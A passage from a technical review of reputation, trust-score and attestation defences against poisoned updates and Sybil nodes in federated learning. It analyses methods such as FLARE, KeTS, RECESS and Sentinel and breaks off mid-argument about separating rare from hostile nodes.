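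*FLARE* states the principle of slow gain and fast loss more simply. A good round adds 0.05 to a node's reputation and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15. One bad round therefore cancels three good ones, and a node breaks even if the server flags it in exactly a quarter of rounds. The alternating attacker in the paper's tests attacked 30% of the time. If the server caught it every time, it would lose 0.10 over ten rounds. An attacker that limited itself to 20% would gain 0.10 and could go on indefinitely. (In the published pseudocode the server also recomputes the reputation from scratch whenever it scores a node, which overwrites these adjustments before they can affect the node's weight. Since removing them lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average, the code presumably differs.)

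A harsher response is to exclude a node permanently. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) derived a blocking rule for their method, adaptive federated averaging, from the same Beta distribution. The server blocks a node once it is sufficiently likely that the node's chance of sending a good update is below one half. Because the rule uses the whole distribution instead of just its mean, the server does not block a new node after one bad round.

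The rule still takes longer to block a node with a good past. Suppose the server starts from a flat distribution, counts all rounds equally and requires 95% certainty. It then needs four rounds to block a newcomer that sends only bad updates, but 19 bad updates to block a node that first sent ten good ones. Discounting older rounds would shorten the delay. Permanent exclusion also means that a node blocked by mistake stays blocked, deprives the model of whatever it could have learned from the node's data, and achieves little if the same party can return under a new name.

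### Comparing a node with its own past

A record can hold a node's earlier updates as well as the verdicts on them. The server can then compare a node's new update with its earlier ones. This is attractive when data is heterogeneous, because an honest node with rare data may send updates that differ from other nodes' in every round but are consistent with its own earlier updates.

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, build a trust score entirely from this comparison. Every node starts with a score of 1. If $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the node's current and previous updates, the server subtracts

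$$0.1\,\Big(1-\cos(g_i, g_i') + \lVert g_i - g_i'\rVert\Big)$$

If the cosine is negative, the node's score drops straight to zero. Scores never rise, and a node at zero never takes part again. The server chooses nodes partly by score, which keeps low-scoring nodes out of many rounds. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, finds the last dip before 1, and averages the updates of the nodes that score above that dip.

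The method relies on honest nodes consistently pulling the model towards the same data, while attacks that search afresh each round for the most damaging update tend to produce updates that vary more from round to round. Gangwal and colleagues tested it on heterogeneous data with 50 or 100 nodes, 20% of them hostile, using six attacks, including Min-Max and those that Fang, Cao and colleagues designed for Krum and the trimmed mean. Under every attack, accuracy stayed above 82% on MNIST, compared with 84% for plain averaging without attackers. It stayed above 60% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where plain averaging without attackers reached 63% and 71%.

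The build-then-betray attacker does badly here. When nodes trained honestly at first and then attacked, their updates reversed direction and their scores immediately fell to zero. The same happened in a second test, in which attackers switched to honest training. Gangwal and colleagues count this as a success, but repairing a faulty device may cause the same sudden change, in which case the server would expel the device after the repair, having tolerated it while it was faulty.

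A score that can only fall also limits how long training can last. An honest node whose updates have length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the node's previous update loses about 0.032 per round and reaches zero after 31 rounds. In the experiments, honest updates changed less between rounds, and training took at most 50 rounds in the main tests. Typical cross-device jobs run for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise, two successive updates from one node will often have a negative cosine, and the rule will expel the node.

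The more serious weakness is that a malicious node can behave consistently, for example by reversing every update it sends. Against this attack on Fashion-MNIST, KeTS reached 30% accuracy, while the median reached 60% and Krum 69%. Gangwal and colleagues raised KeTS's accuracy to 73% by also comparing each update with a running average of past global updates, but this version, unlike the original, needs an honest majority.

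Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, ask more of a node's history. Their server predicts each node's next update from its last one and from how far the global model has moved since:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

The server uses earlier rounds to estimate the matrix $H$, which describes how updates change as the model changes. The server also averages each node's prediction errors over recent rounds and checks whether the nodes fall into separate groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors.

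An honest update should shrink as the model approaches the node's own optimum, and the prediction takes that into account. Suppose a node's data favours the model $(3,4)$ and an honest update is the remaining distance, so that $H$ multiplies the change in the model by $-1$. The global model moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. An honest node sent $(3,4)$ before the move, so the server predicts $(2,3)$, and the node sends exactly that. A node that reverses its updates sent $(-3,-4)$, so the server predicts $(-4,-5)$, but the node sends $(-2,-3)$, an error of 2.8. The prediction can therefore expose a steady reversal, which a comparison of successive updates misses. Nodes that train normally on mislabelled data still go undetected, because their updates change just as an honest node's would. The server also needs recent updates from the same nodes, which is realistic for a few hospitals but not for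 millions of phones.

### Why memory can be necessary

History has been optional in the methods described so far. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that attackers who coordinate their updates across rounds can eventually make training diverge, even when their influence in each round is limited and all nodes draw their data from the same distribution.

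Harm from a small shift can build up over many rounds. Suppose the honest values for one parameter average 0.1 in each round, with a standard deviation of 1 because every node trains on a random batch. The attack on the trimmed mean shifts this average by about 0.4 standard deviations, to $-0.3$. The scatter of the honest values cancels out over time while the shift accumulates, so after 100 rounds the steps add up to $-30$ instead of $+10$.

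One of the remedies that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum at the nodes. Each node keeps a running average of its own updates and sends that:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the honest values falls from 1 to 0.23. Attackers must stay near a much narrower range, so the shift falls to 0.09 and the result is just above zero. With $\beta = 0.99$, the result is 0.07, most of the honest step. Averaging reduces the noise from random batches but not the lasting differences between the nodes' data. The second remedy is a clipping procedure that limits how far each node can pull the result.

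Neither remedy requires the server to keep reputations, record who sent what, or judge any node. The theorem therefore supports using memory, but not trust scores. If every hostile value in the example passed the test in its round, a record of verdicts would not help, because the attackers' records would show no failures. Momentum helps because it accumulates the updates themselves, before any test reduces them to a pass or fail.

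*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that gets around the clipping step by using the momentum the server broadcasts.

### Reputations built from several factors

Recent schemes combine kinds of evidence, in the hope that an attacker who satisfies one measure will fail another. *FLARE* uses three factors:

- The consistency factor is a running average of the cosine between a node's update and its own past updates.
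- The anomaly factor falls when the update lies far from the average of the round, measured in standard deviations for each parameter.
- The temporal factor rewards nodes that take part often and respond at regular intervals.

The server adds them up with weights that it adjusts as training proceeds. It ignores nodes far below a moving threshold and weights the rest by reputation. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 nodes hostile, for the full system and with one factor removed:

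| Attack | Full system | No consistency | No anomaly | No temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 87.5% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| Random noise | 88.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Alternating, 30% hostile rounds | 87.0% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Small shift hidden in the honest spread | 29.3% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 20.6% |

Each factor helps, the anomaly factor most and the temporal factor least. The temporal factor matters more against the alternating attacker, which is puzzling, since a node can alternate between good and bad updates without being late. It also penalizes an honest phone with a poor connection. Replacing gradual weights with outright exclusion lowered performance by 8.4 points on average, more than removing any single factor did.

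The most important result is in the last row, which covers ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), an attack in which colluding nodes estimate how much honest updates vary and hide a harmful shift within that range. The model became nearly useless, with an accuracy of 22.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All three factors failed to detect the attack because the harmful updates were consistent, statistically ordinary and on time.

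The paper nevertheless reports that *FLARE* detects attackers well, but its table of F1 scores (which combine false alarms and misses) apparently measures how well the model classifies images. The table gives 0.96 on MNIST when there are no attackers to detect, and its entries for ALIE match the model's accuracies.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) weights each node by only two factors, its reputation and a score for its current update. In each round the server finds the geometric median of the models it receives, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An update within distance 3 of the median scores 1, one beyond distance 7 scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. A node's reputation is a running average of its scores, and its weight is its reputation multiplied by its current score. A node with a reputation of 0.9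 has a weight of 0.9 at distance 2, 0.45 at distance 5 and 0 at distance 8. This addresses the weakness of trusted FedAvg, because a node with a good record still gets no weight for an update far from the median.

The task was to detect malicious traffic on a 5G network, and seven of the ten nodes were hostile. The full method reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the update score alone and 78.5% for reputation alone. Reputation alone did worst because a node's reputation takes time to fall, and the attackers did damage before it fell.

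These figures support using both factors, but the method is fragile. Raising the outer threshold from 7 to 20 cut accuracy to 72.6%. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive strictness, but a higher threshold admits more distant models. A hostile majority that agrees on a target can also move the geometric median anywhere, so the result with seven hostile nodes presumably depended on how their models were spread. Sheikhi and colleagues say that all their comparisons with other methods are statistically significant at the 5% level, but six of the nine p-values they list are above 0.05. They also concede that a strategic attacker could build up trust and then attack selectively.

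*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, from August 2026, gives each node one reputation within a training task and another across tasks. During a task, the server blends each update with those of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with good reputations, and then applies Multi-Krum. Nodes that pass gain reputation. At the end of the task, the server moves each node's long-term reputation towards the task's result, quickly if the result was poor and slowly if it was good.

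Here too, a long record protects a node that turns hostile, because the formula gives the past more weight as a node completes more tasks. Suppose the past counts for at most half after a poor result, and two nodes with a reputation of 0.9 both score 0.1 on their next task. The node with a long record, whose past counts for the full half, falls to 0.5, while a new node whose past counts for only a tenth falls to 0.18.

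The experiments compare the same filter with and without reputation. With 6 of 20 nodes hostile, across three datasets and three attacks, the two versions' detection rates never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, and their false-alarm rates never differed by more than 2.1. Doubling reputation's influence from the best setting cut detection from 97% to 92%. When a backdoor attack began only at round 60, the scheme caught 98% of hostile updates, but so did plain Multi-Krum, which keeps no record of earlier rounds.

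The paper also reports a wide gap between the final reputations of honest and hostile nodes, for instance 0.82 and 0.10 on heterogeneous Fashion-MNIST. These numbers come from a simulation that drew each node's verdicts at random, using the detection and false-alarm rates measured earlier. Every honest node therefore had the same chance of a false alarm in every round, whereas in practice a few nodes with rare data may get most of the false alarms. Part of the gap also seems to be built into the simulation, which gave honest nodes 0.97 and hostile ones 0.76 even for a defence that never rejected any node.

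A reputation can do harm if it is based on poor judgments. *Secure-CHG* scores nodes by an estimate of their contribution to training, which depends partly on the loss each node reports for itself. In one test, 2 of 10 nodes relabelled dogs as cats. When the server used the contribution scores alone, the hostile nodes earned high scores early on and the attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 47% under plain averaging. Also filtering updates in the early rounds, before those nodes could build up high scores, cut the success rate to 19%.

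## Checking the sender, the device and the message

To maintain reputations, the server has to check each node's identity. It can do this, and run several related checks, without examining the numbers in an update. The checks address four separate questions: whether the message arrived unaltered, who sent it, whether the expected software produced it, and whether its content is sound.

An update can pass checks on its sender, device and message and still harm the model. Suppose a hospital trains on scans for which a clerk has swapped the labels of two diseases, so its update teaches the model to confuse them. The hospital signs the update with a private key, and the server verifies the signature with the matching public key. Verification fails if anyone changes any parameter in transit. A credential from a health authority shows that the key belongs to a real hospital. An attestation report,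 a statement about the running software signed by secure hardware in the hospital's computer, shows that the approved training program ran.

| Check | Unaltered? | Who sent it? | Expected software? | Sound content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes | The holder of a key | No | No |
| Credential | Only with a signature | A party that an authority has approved | No | No |
| Device attestation | Only with a signature | A genuine device, owner unknown | The system and the app | No |
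| Attested training run | Yes | A genuine device, owner unknown | The training code as it ran | No |

### Credentials for hospitals

Abramson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, built a prototype in which a health authority issues credentials to hospitals. The researcher who coordinates the training asks each hospital for its credential and checks that:

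- the issuer's public key, found through a public ledger, matches the signature;
- the hospital knows a secret number bound into the credential, so that it can't be using somebody else's;
- the issuer had the authority to issue this kind of credential;
- the issuer has not revoked it;
- its contents meet the requirements for taking part.

Without the check on the issuer's authority, anyone could join with a credential they wrote themselves. In a test, malicious agents tried this, and the system rejected them along with agents that had no credentials. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not prevent poisoning. It lowers the risk, because the authority can vet participants when they register and remove them if they misbehave. Stolen credentials and approved participants who later become malicious are outside its scope.

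### Attestation at Google

Hospitals can identify themselves when they join a training job, but phone users generally shouldn't have to. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones. The system was designed to let devices take part anonymously, so the server could not authenticate their users. Instead, it used Android's remote attestation to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps joined.

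Android's current key attestation uses a chain of certificates to link a key held in the phone's secure hardware to a root certificate signed by Google. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the chain on a separate trusted server, not on the phone itself. Before Android 7.0, a remote server could not reliably verify that a key was in secure hardware, according to Android's *Key and ID attestation*.

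Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They also mentioned a case that attestation does not cover, in which a content farm uses uncompromised phones to steer the model. The phones and the app are genuine, but the operator feeds the app misleading text.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in production for Google's Gboard keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. Google's servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter as long as the hardware works as intended.

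In this design, the phone checks the server before uploading anything. It confirms that a public log lists both the key-management software and the exact program that may process its data. The key-management software then releases decryption keys only to that program. The design is meant to protect privacy, but it also limits poisoning. Because the server computes the updates, a hostile phone can no longer write an arbitrary one, though it can still upload false examples.

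### Attesting the training run

Where nodes do compute their own updates, attestation can cover the training as well as the device. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built such a system, called Sentinel:

1. The server sends each node the model and a fresh random number, the challenge.
2. While the node trains, a recorder inside its TEE logs which parts of the program run and how they use the data, learning rate, weights, gradients and loss.
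3. The TEE signs the log, the update and the challenge together. Because of the challenge, the node can't reuse a report from an earlier round.
4. The server compares the log with the expected course of the program and discards the update if anything differs.

On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, an attack that redirected the program to a malicious training routine planted a backdoor with 99.9% success under Krum, 28.3% under FLTrust and 0% under Sentinel. The 0% is limited evidence of Sentinel's security, because the tests only included attacks that redirected the program or replaced its output, which are the two things the recorder is designed to detect. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, recording added 9% to 20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use, and the server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report.

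Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once training begins, so labels swapped the day before would pass. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, extend the proof back to the sensor. Earlier proofs of execution covered only programs that take no outside input and remember nothing from previous runs. Training does both, since it starts from the server's weights and uses readings collected over days. Their system, SLAPP, therefore proves each run of the sensing code that adds a reading to the dataset, and then proves that the training code used that dataset, without revealing the readings. (Guo and Paverd (2024), in *ExclaveFL*, similarly link proofs for each step of data handling into a record of the whole training computation.)

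Checking a device's software cannot establish that its sensor readings reflect real conditions. For example, someone can hold a lighter under a genuine thermometer to make a room seem hotter than it is. SLAPP excludes physical manipulation of the hardware from its threat model, and Sentinel does not directly defend against attacks on sensor inputs.

### Trust in what the server sends

Nodes rely on the server's messages too. In the prototype by Abramson and colleagues, each hospital requires a credential from the researcher, because a hostile researcher could send a "model" that copies the private data instead of training on it. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), devices verify the code in the server's TEE before they report any data.

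A dishonest operator can also use Sybils against the nodes. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe a server that is allowed to see only the sum of many users' values. The operator includes one real user and invents the rest, all with the value zero, so the sum equals the real user's value. They propose letting each device verify that the server will limit that device's contribution and add enough random noise to hide it, even if every other participant is fake.

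The server can also turn its own messages into a test. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, have it send each node a specially constructed gradient in place of the real aggregate and judge the node by its reply. Like KeTS, the method assumes that honest nodes behave more consistently than attackers. A test round works as follows:

1. The server sets aside normal training for the round. It takes node $i$'s last update, scales it to length 1, and adds noise to the first 10% of its entries until the direction has turned by about 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95).
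2. It sends the result to the node as though it were the aggregate. Each node gets a different one.
3. The node trains as usual and replies with an update $h_i$.
4. The server computes the cosine $c_i$ between the test gradient and the reply, and from it the abnormality:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} -c_i\,\lVert h_i\rVert & \text{if } c_i < 0\\[2pt] -c_i/\lVert h_i\rVert & \text{if } c_i \ge 0\end{cases}$$

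Every node starts with a trust score $T_i$ of 1, and a test changes it by $-0.1\,A_i$, where $A_i$ is the abnormality of the node's reply. A reply of length 2 with a cosine of $-0.5$ has an abnormality of 1 and lowers the score by 0.1. After ten such replies the score reaches zero, and the server permanently bars the node. A reply twice as long lowers the score by 0.2. Scores rise only after a run of good tests, for example ten. Each node's weight in the aggregate is proportional to $e^{T_i}$.

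The exponential weighting only modestly reduces the influence of nodes with low trust scores. A node with a score of 0.1, one bad test away from exclusion, still has 41% of the weight of a node with a score of 1. Most of the protection must therefore come from excluding nodes.

These accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with 50 nodes, 20% of which were hostile and knew all the honest updates. Plain averaging reached 66% without an attack.

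| Attack | Krum | Median | FLTrust | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| ALIE | 51% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Attack by Fang, Cao and colleagues | 35% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| Min-Max | 51% | 27% | 52% | 62% |
| Attack tailored to the aggregation rule | 22% | 30% | 46% | 60% |

RECESS did best where the others did worst. It also kept 58% accuracy under Min-Max on strongly heterogeneous data, against 2% for FLDetector. (That comparison is doubtful, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%.)

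RECESS, like KeTS, fails to detect an attacker that behaves consistently. When hostile nodes planted a backdoor and multiplied their updates, the backdoor succeeded every time under RECESS, as it did with no defence. With flipped labels, accuracy was 44% under RECESS and 41% with no defence. Yan and colleagues fixed both problems by replacing the weighted average with the median, which again requires most participants to be honest.

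An attacker that knows about RECESS can check whether the gradient it received resembles its own last update, and behave well if so. On a dataset of handwritten characters, this cut accuracy from 80% to 35% when the detection frequency, apparently the number of test rounds, was 10. Accuracy returned to 80% at a frequency of 200, but in a run of 1,500 rounds that takes about an eighth of the rounds away from training. The test also depends on nodes being unable to verify what they receive. If they could confirm that a message was the true aggregate, or compare messages with one another, they would detect the test immediately.

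A more basic flaw is that the published formula sets no upper limit on the reward for good behaviour. Suppose a hostile node passes ten tests in a row with replies of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9. Its abnormality is $-90$, so its score jumps from 1 to 10. Honest nodes with replies of length 1 and the same cosine rise only to 1.09. Among 49 of them, the hostile node now has 99% of the weight, and its next update can be any length. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers gain little by first building up trust, partly because real nodes often take part only once. But the server couldn't give such nodes ten tests either, and the paper reports no experiment with an attacker that builds up trust first.

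### Evidence from the radio signal

When robots, drones and cars communicate by radio, their signals provide evidence about the sender beyond the message's contents. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini et al., 2023) surveys ways to use this evidence. For example, Sybils that share one transmitter send from the same place, so the angle at which their signals arrive can reveal them. A receiver can also compare a sender's reported position with the strength and direction of its signal.

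Any single measurement is unreliable because signals bounce off walls and fade. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, therefore treat each one as a noisy trust observation $x_i(t)$ between 0 and 1. They assume that the observations average more than one half for legitimate nodes and less than one half for hostile ones. Akgün, Gil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, use the same model, in which the receiver keeps a running sum

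$$B_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(x_i(t) - \tfrac12\Big)$$

and trusts node $i$ as long as the sum is not negative.

Suppose each observation is 0 or 1, and that it is 1 with probability 0.6 for a legitimate node and 0.4 for a hostile one. A single observation is wrong 40% of the time. If we subtract 0.5 from each observation and add up the results, the sum after 100 observations is about $+10$ for a legitimate node and $-10$ for a hostile one, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so its sign is wrong about 2% of the time. After 400 observations, the sums are about $+40$ and $-40$ but the standard deviation has only doubled, and errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Errors become rarer because the expected sum grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

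This calculation does not depend on the number of hostile nodes, because the receiver never compares nodes with one another. If 90 of 100 nodes are hostile, the receiver still wrongly trusts only two or three of them after 100 observations. Yemini and colleagues prove that the legitimate nodes can then reach the true optimum of a strongly convex problem even when they are a minority, if they form a connected network. To limit the damage from early mistakes, their method lets a node collect a chosen number of observations before deciding which nodes to trust.

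Both papers assume that the observations are independent over time, although Yemini and colleagues discuss relaxing this. If a wall distorts an honest robot's signal in the same way every time, more measurements only reinforce the wrong answer. The average must also stay on the correct side of one half, whatever the attacker does.

The strongest assumption is that hostile nodes' radio signals differ from those of honest nodes. The signals of a Sybil or a node that lies about its position may well differ. But a robot that sends poisoned updates while reporting its true position looks legitimate, so radio evidence helps to establish who sent an update but not whether its content is sound. A server that reaches phones over the internet also cannot collect this evidence.

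### Cheap identities

A trust score constrains a participant only if they can't easily get a new identity. *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper in which John Douceur named the attack, argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can practically always pose as many. FoolsGold tries to recognise Sybils by their similar updates, but if a node returns under a new name after each offence, its updates need not resemble any others in the current round.

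Take the Beta reputation with the discounts used earlier, where a new node starts at 0.5. If the server catches a node in every round, its reputation drops to 0.33 after the first and eventually to about 0.05. If the node returns under a new name each time, it never falls below 0.33, which gives it about seven times the influence. With free identities, the starting score is in effect the lowest score a node ever has to begin a round with, and every penalty below it is empty. The same applies to RECESS, where a barred node can come back with a score of 1 and the full weight that goes with it. (Yan and colleagues set aside attacks with fake nodes as unrealistic.)

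Starting newcomers with low trust scores slows an attacker that keeps changing identities, but doesn't stop it. Suppose a node's updates are given no weight until it has completed 15 good rounds. An attacker that abandons each identity after one hostile update must then do 15 rounds of honest work per attack. But if it runs 16 identities with staggered start dates, it can still submit one hostile update every round.

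The rule's burden on honest nodes depends on how often they take part. For five hospitals that train together for hundreds of rounds, the wait is trivial. Daly and colleagues report that under Google's older system, 8.5 million phones contributed to one model over 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. That is about 2.3 rounds per phone, so a 15-round wait would exclude nearly all of them.

A low but positive starting weight is gentler on newcomers, but it shifts the model towards veterans. If 100 veterans each have a weight of 0.8 and 900 newcomers each have 0.05, the veterans have 64% of the influence despite being a tenth of the participants. They may well be unusual, since the older system was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. If everyone in a round is new, the low starting weight has no effect, because the server divides by the total weight.

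Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that choosing the right number cannot fully resolve this dilemma. In their model, strangers deal with each other repeatedly, can change their names and sometimes make mistakes. No arrangement sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment. Friedman and Resnick discussed two ways to make it harder to replace an identity. An entry fee lets the community trust newcomers but keeps out those who can't afford it. A free pseudonym that its owner can never replace preserves anonymity but makes a bad record permanent.

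Device attestation could support something close to the second option if the server allowed one anonymous identity per genuine phone. An attacker would then have to buy a phone for each Sybil, which would stop someone running a script on a laptop but not a content farm. A hospital credential is much harder to replace, and the authority can refuse to issue another. This is a good reason to start hospitals with a higher score than phones, even though the credential reveals nothing about their data.

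Existing members could also vouch for newcomers, but Sybils can vouch for one another. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation formula can resist this if it depends only on who vouches for whom and treats all members alike. An attacker can copy the entire network using Sybils, and the copy of the most trusted member receives the same reputation as the original.

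They found that a formula can resist Sybils if it measures trust from a particular starting point and limits how much can flow along each link. Suppose the server trusts node A at 0.9, A trusts node M at 0.2, and no other node that the server trusts vouches for M. M can create any number of Sybils to vouch for itself, but at most 0.2 can reach it, because all trust has to pass through the link from A. Such a formula also gives zero trust to an honest newcomer if nobody vouches for them.

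## Accepting, down-weighting or rejecting, and the cost to honest nodes

A trust score has no effect until the server acts on it. Suppose nine nodes propose raising a parameter by 1 and a tenth proposes lowering it by 5. If the tenth node is honest and simply has unusual data, the server should apply the plain average, 0.4. If the node is hostile, the server should ignore it and apply 1. The usual responses give these results:

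| Response to the tenth node | Aggregate | Error if it is honest | Error if it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the update | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reject the update | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Give it a weight of 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Shorten it to length 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pick the node half as often as the others | 0.7 on average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Permanently excluding the node means rejecting its update in every later round. In each row the two errors add up to 0.6, so a milder response only moves error from one case to the other. But it avoids the worst outcome in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it when the score is unreliable.

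*FLARE* combines most of these responses. The server prefers nodes with good reputations when it chooses who takes part, and it shortens every update that is longer than the round's median length. It then compares each node's reputation with a threshold $\Theta$. Nodes at or above $\Theta$ get full weight, nodes between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ get their reputation divided by $\Theta$, and the rest get nothing. With $\Theta=0.6$, a node with a reputation of 0.45 has a weight of 0.75, and a node with 0.25 has none. (The pseudocode uses the reputation itself as the weight, which would give the first node 0.45.)

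Shortening updates to the median length also routinely affects honest nodes, because about half the updates in any round are longer than the median. A node whose data the model handles badly is likely to send long updates, so its updates are probably shortened more than most.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest threshold is a constant. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) accepts an update only if its score exceeds a fixed value $\Gamma$. This rule can accept every update in a good round and none in a bad one. Late in training, honest updates are mostly noise and agree less with any reference, so their scores fall, and a cut-off that works in round 10 may reject most honest nodes in round 500.

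A relative threshold moves with the scores. SignGuard, one of the earlier methods that Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, used for comparison, first removes updates whose length is outside set multiples of the median length. FLAegis itself draws the line between clusters:

1. The server divides the range of parameter values into 45 equal bands and replaces each value in an update with the symbol for its band. This removes small fluctuations.
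2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of converted updates.
3. A clustering algorithm estimates how many groups there are. If it finds only one, the server accepts everybody.
4. If it finds more, the server splits the nodes into two groups and rejects the smaller one, on the assumption that most nodes are honest.

Relative rules tend to reject some nodes even when all of them are honest. In tests with 50 nodes holding handwritten characters, FLAegis classified every node correctly when 10% to 40% of them flipped labels. With no hostile nodes, it still flagged 18% to 24% of them. Apparently the split separates conspicuous attackers from honest nodes, but falls somewhere among the honest nodes when there are no attackers.

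A third approach derives the threshold from the scores expected of honest nodes. LoMar, as Mármol Campos and colleagues describe it, checks whether an update lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. A formula limits the probability that an honest node's score exceeds a given value, so the server can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match. (They describe the server as flagging scores *below* the threshold, which doesn't fit that formula and looks like a reversal.) The threshold's reliability depends on how accurate the statistical model of honest nodes is. Under ALIE, the attack that hides a shift within the spread of honest updates, LoMar classified only 40% to 60% of nodes correctly.

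*FLARE* adjusts its threshold during training:

$$\Theta = \Theta_{base} + \gamma \cdot \text{convergence} - \delta \cdot \text{anomaly rate}$$

The server becomes stricter as the model settles, but the minus sign makes it more lenient when it has recently found many suspicious updates. This prevents a burst of false alarms from leaving the round without updates. However, a few nodes could send obviously bad updates to make the server more likely to accept subtler ones from their accomplices.

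When every score is zero, or no node passes the threshold, a weighted average divides zero by zero. The published algorithms for *GuardFed* and *FLARE* have no rule for this case. The server could leave the model unchanged, which is safe for one round, but an attacker that can make every node score badly could then stall training. The server could instead apply its own reference update, if it has one, as Perifanis and Pavlidis do. Equal weights would be the worst choice, because they give full influence to nodes that have all just failed the test.

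### How false alarms add up

Take 100 nodes, 5 of them hostile, and a test that flags 95% of hostile nodes and 5% of honest ones. It flags 4.75 hostile nodes on average, and also 4.75 of the 95 honest ones. Half of the flagged nodes are therefore honest, even though the test is right 95% of the time. The share depends heavily on how many nodes are hostile:

| Hostile nodes among 100 | Hostile nodes flagged | Honest nodes flagged | Honest share of flagged nodes |
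|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| 20 | 19 | 4 | 17% |

Researchers commonly test with at least 20% of nodes hostile, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in a system with few attackers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports good detection with 40% of nodes hostile, but acknowledges that such a high share is unlikely in practice. High overall detection accuracy doesn't show that flags are reliable either, because a server that never flags anyone is about 95% accurate when 5 of 100 nodes are hostile.

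The errors also accumulate. If one flag means permanent exclusion and errors are independent from round to round, an honest node survives 20 rounds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, which leaves about 34 of the original 95 honest nodes. The server would have caught nearly all the hostile nodes within the first two rounds, so almost all the nodes it excluded later would be honest.

The server can fix this version of the problem by requiring several flags before it excludes a node. With a threshold of five flags in 20 rounds, it wrongly excludes about 0.3% of honest nodes and still catches practically every node that attacks in every round. FedDMC, another method in the comparison by Mármol Campos and colleagues, similarly takes a running average of its verdicts on each node before deciding.

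But the errors are often not independent. Suppose the test flags the same five honest nodes every time because their data is unusual. The server then loses only those five, however long it trains, and repeating the test will not correct the mistake. Average accuracy may hardly change, but the model never learns the patterns found only in those nodes' data.

Average accuracy may reveal little about the harm done by rejecting honest nodes. When FLAegis ran with plain averaging and no attackers, it rejected roughly a fifth of the nodes, yet accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% when the server accepted every node. Each node held 47 of the 62 characters on average, so the remaining nodes could make up for the missing data. If a rejected node were the only hospital treating some disease, the other nodes could not replace its data on that disease.

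Exclusion also harms the node itself. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to its reputation, exclusion from later tasks, missed payments and fewer chances to collaborate, and raises the possibility that losing a legitimate participant does more harm than missing an attacker. As a rough guide, when half of the flagged nodes are honest, excluding them is worthwhile only if admitting an attacker does more harm than losing an honest node, and when 84% are honest, admitting an attacker must do more than five times as much harm.

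### Why no score can always separate rare from hostile

A better score would raise fewer false alarms, but under common conditions no score can eliminate them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, consider a node whose update looks "weird". It may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or a valuable source of specialised data. The argument that the server can't tell has three premises:

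1. The server sees only the updates.
2. An honest node may have data so unusual that its updates differ greatly from everyone else's.
3. A hostile node can send exactly what such an honest node would send, in every round.

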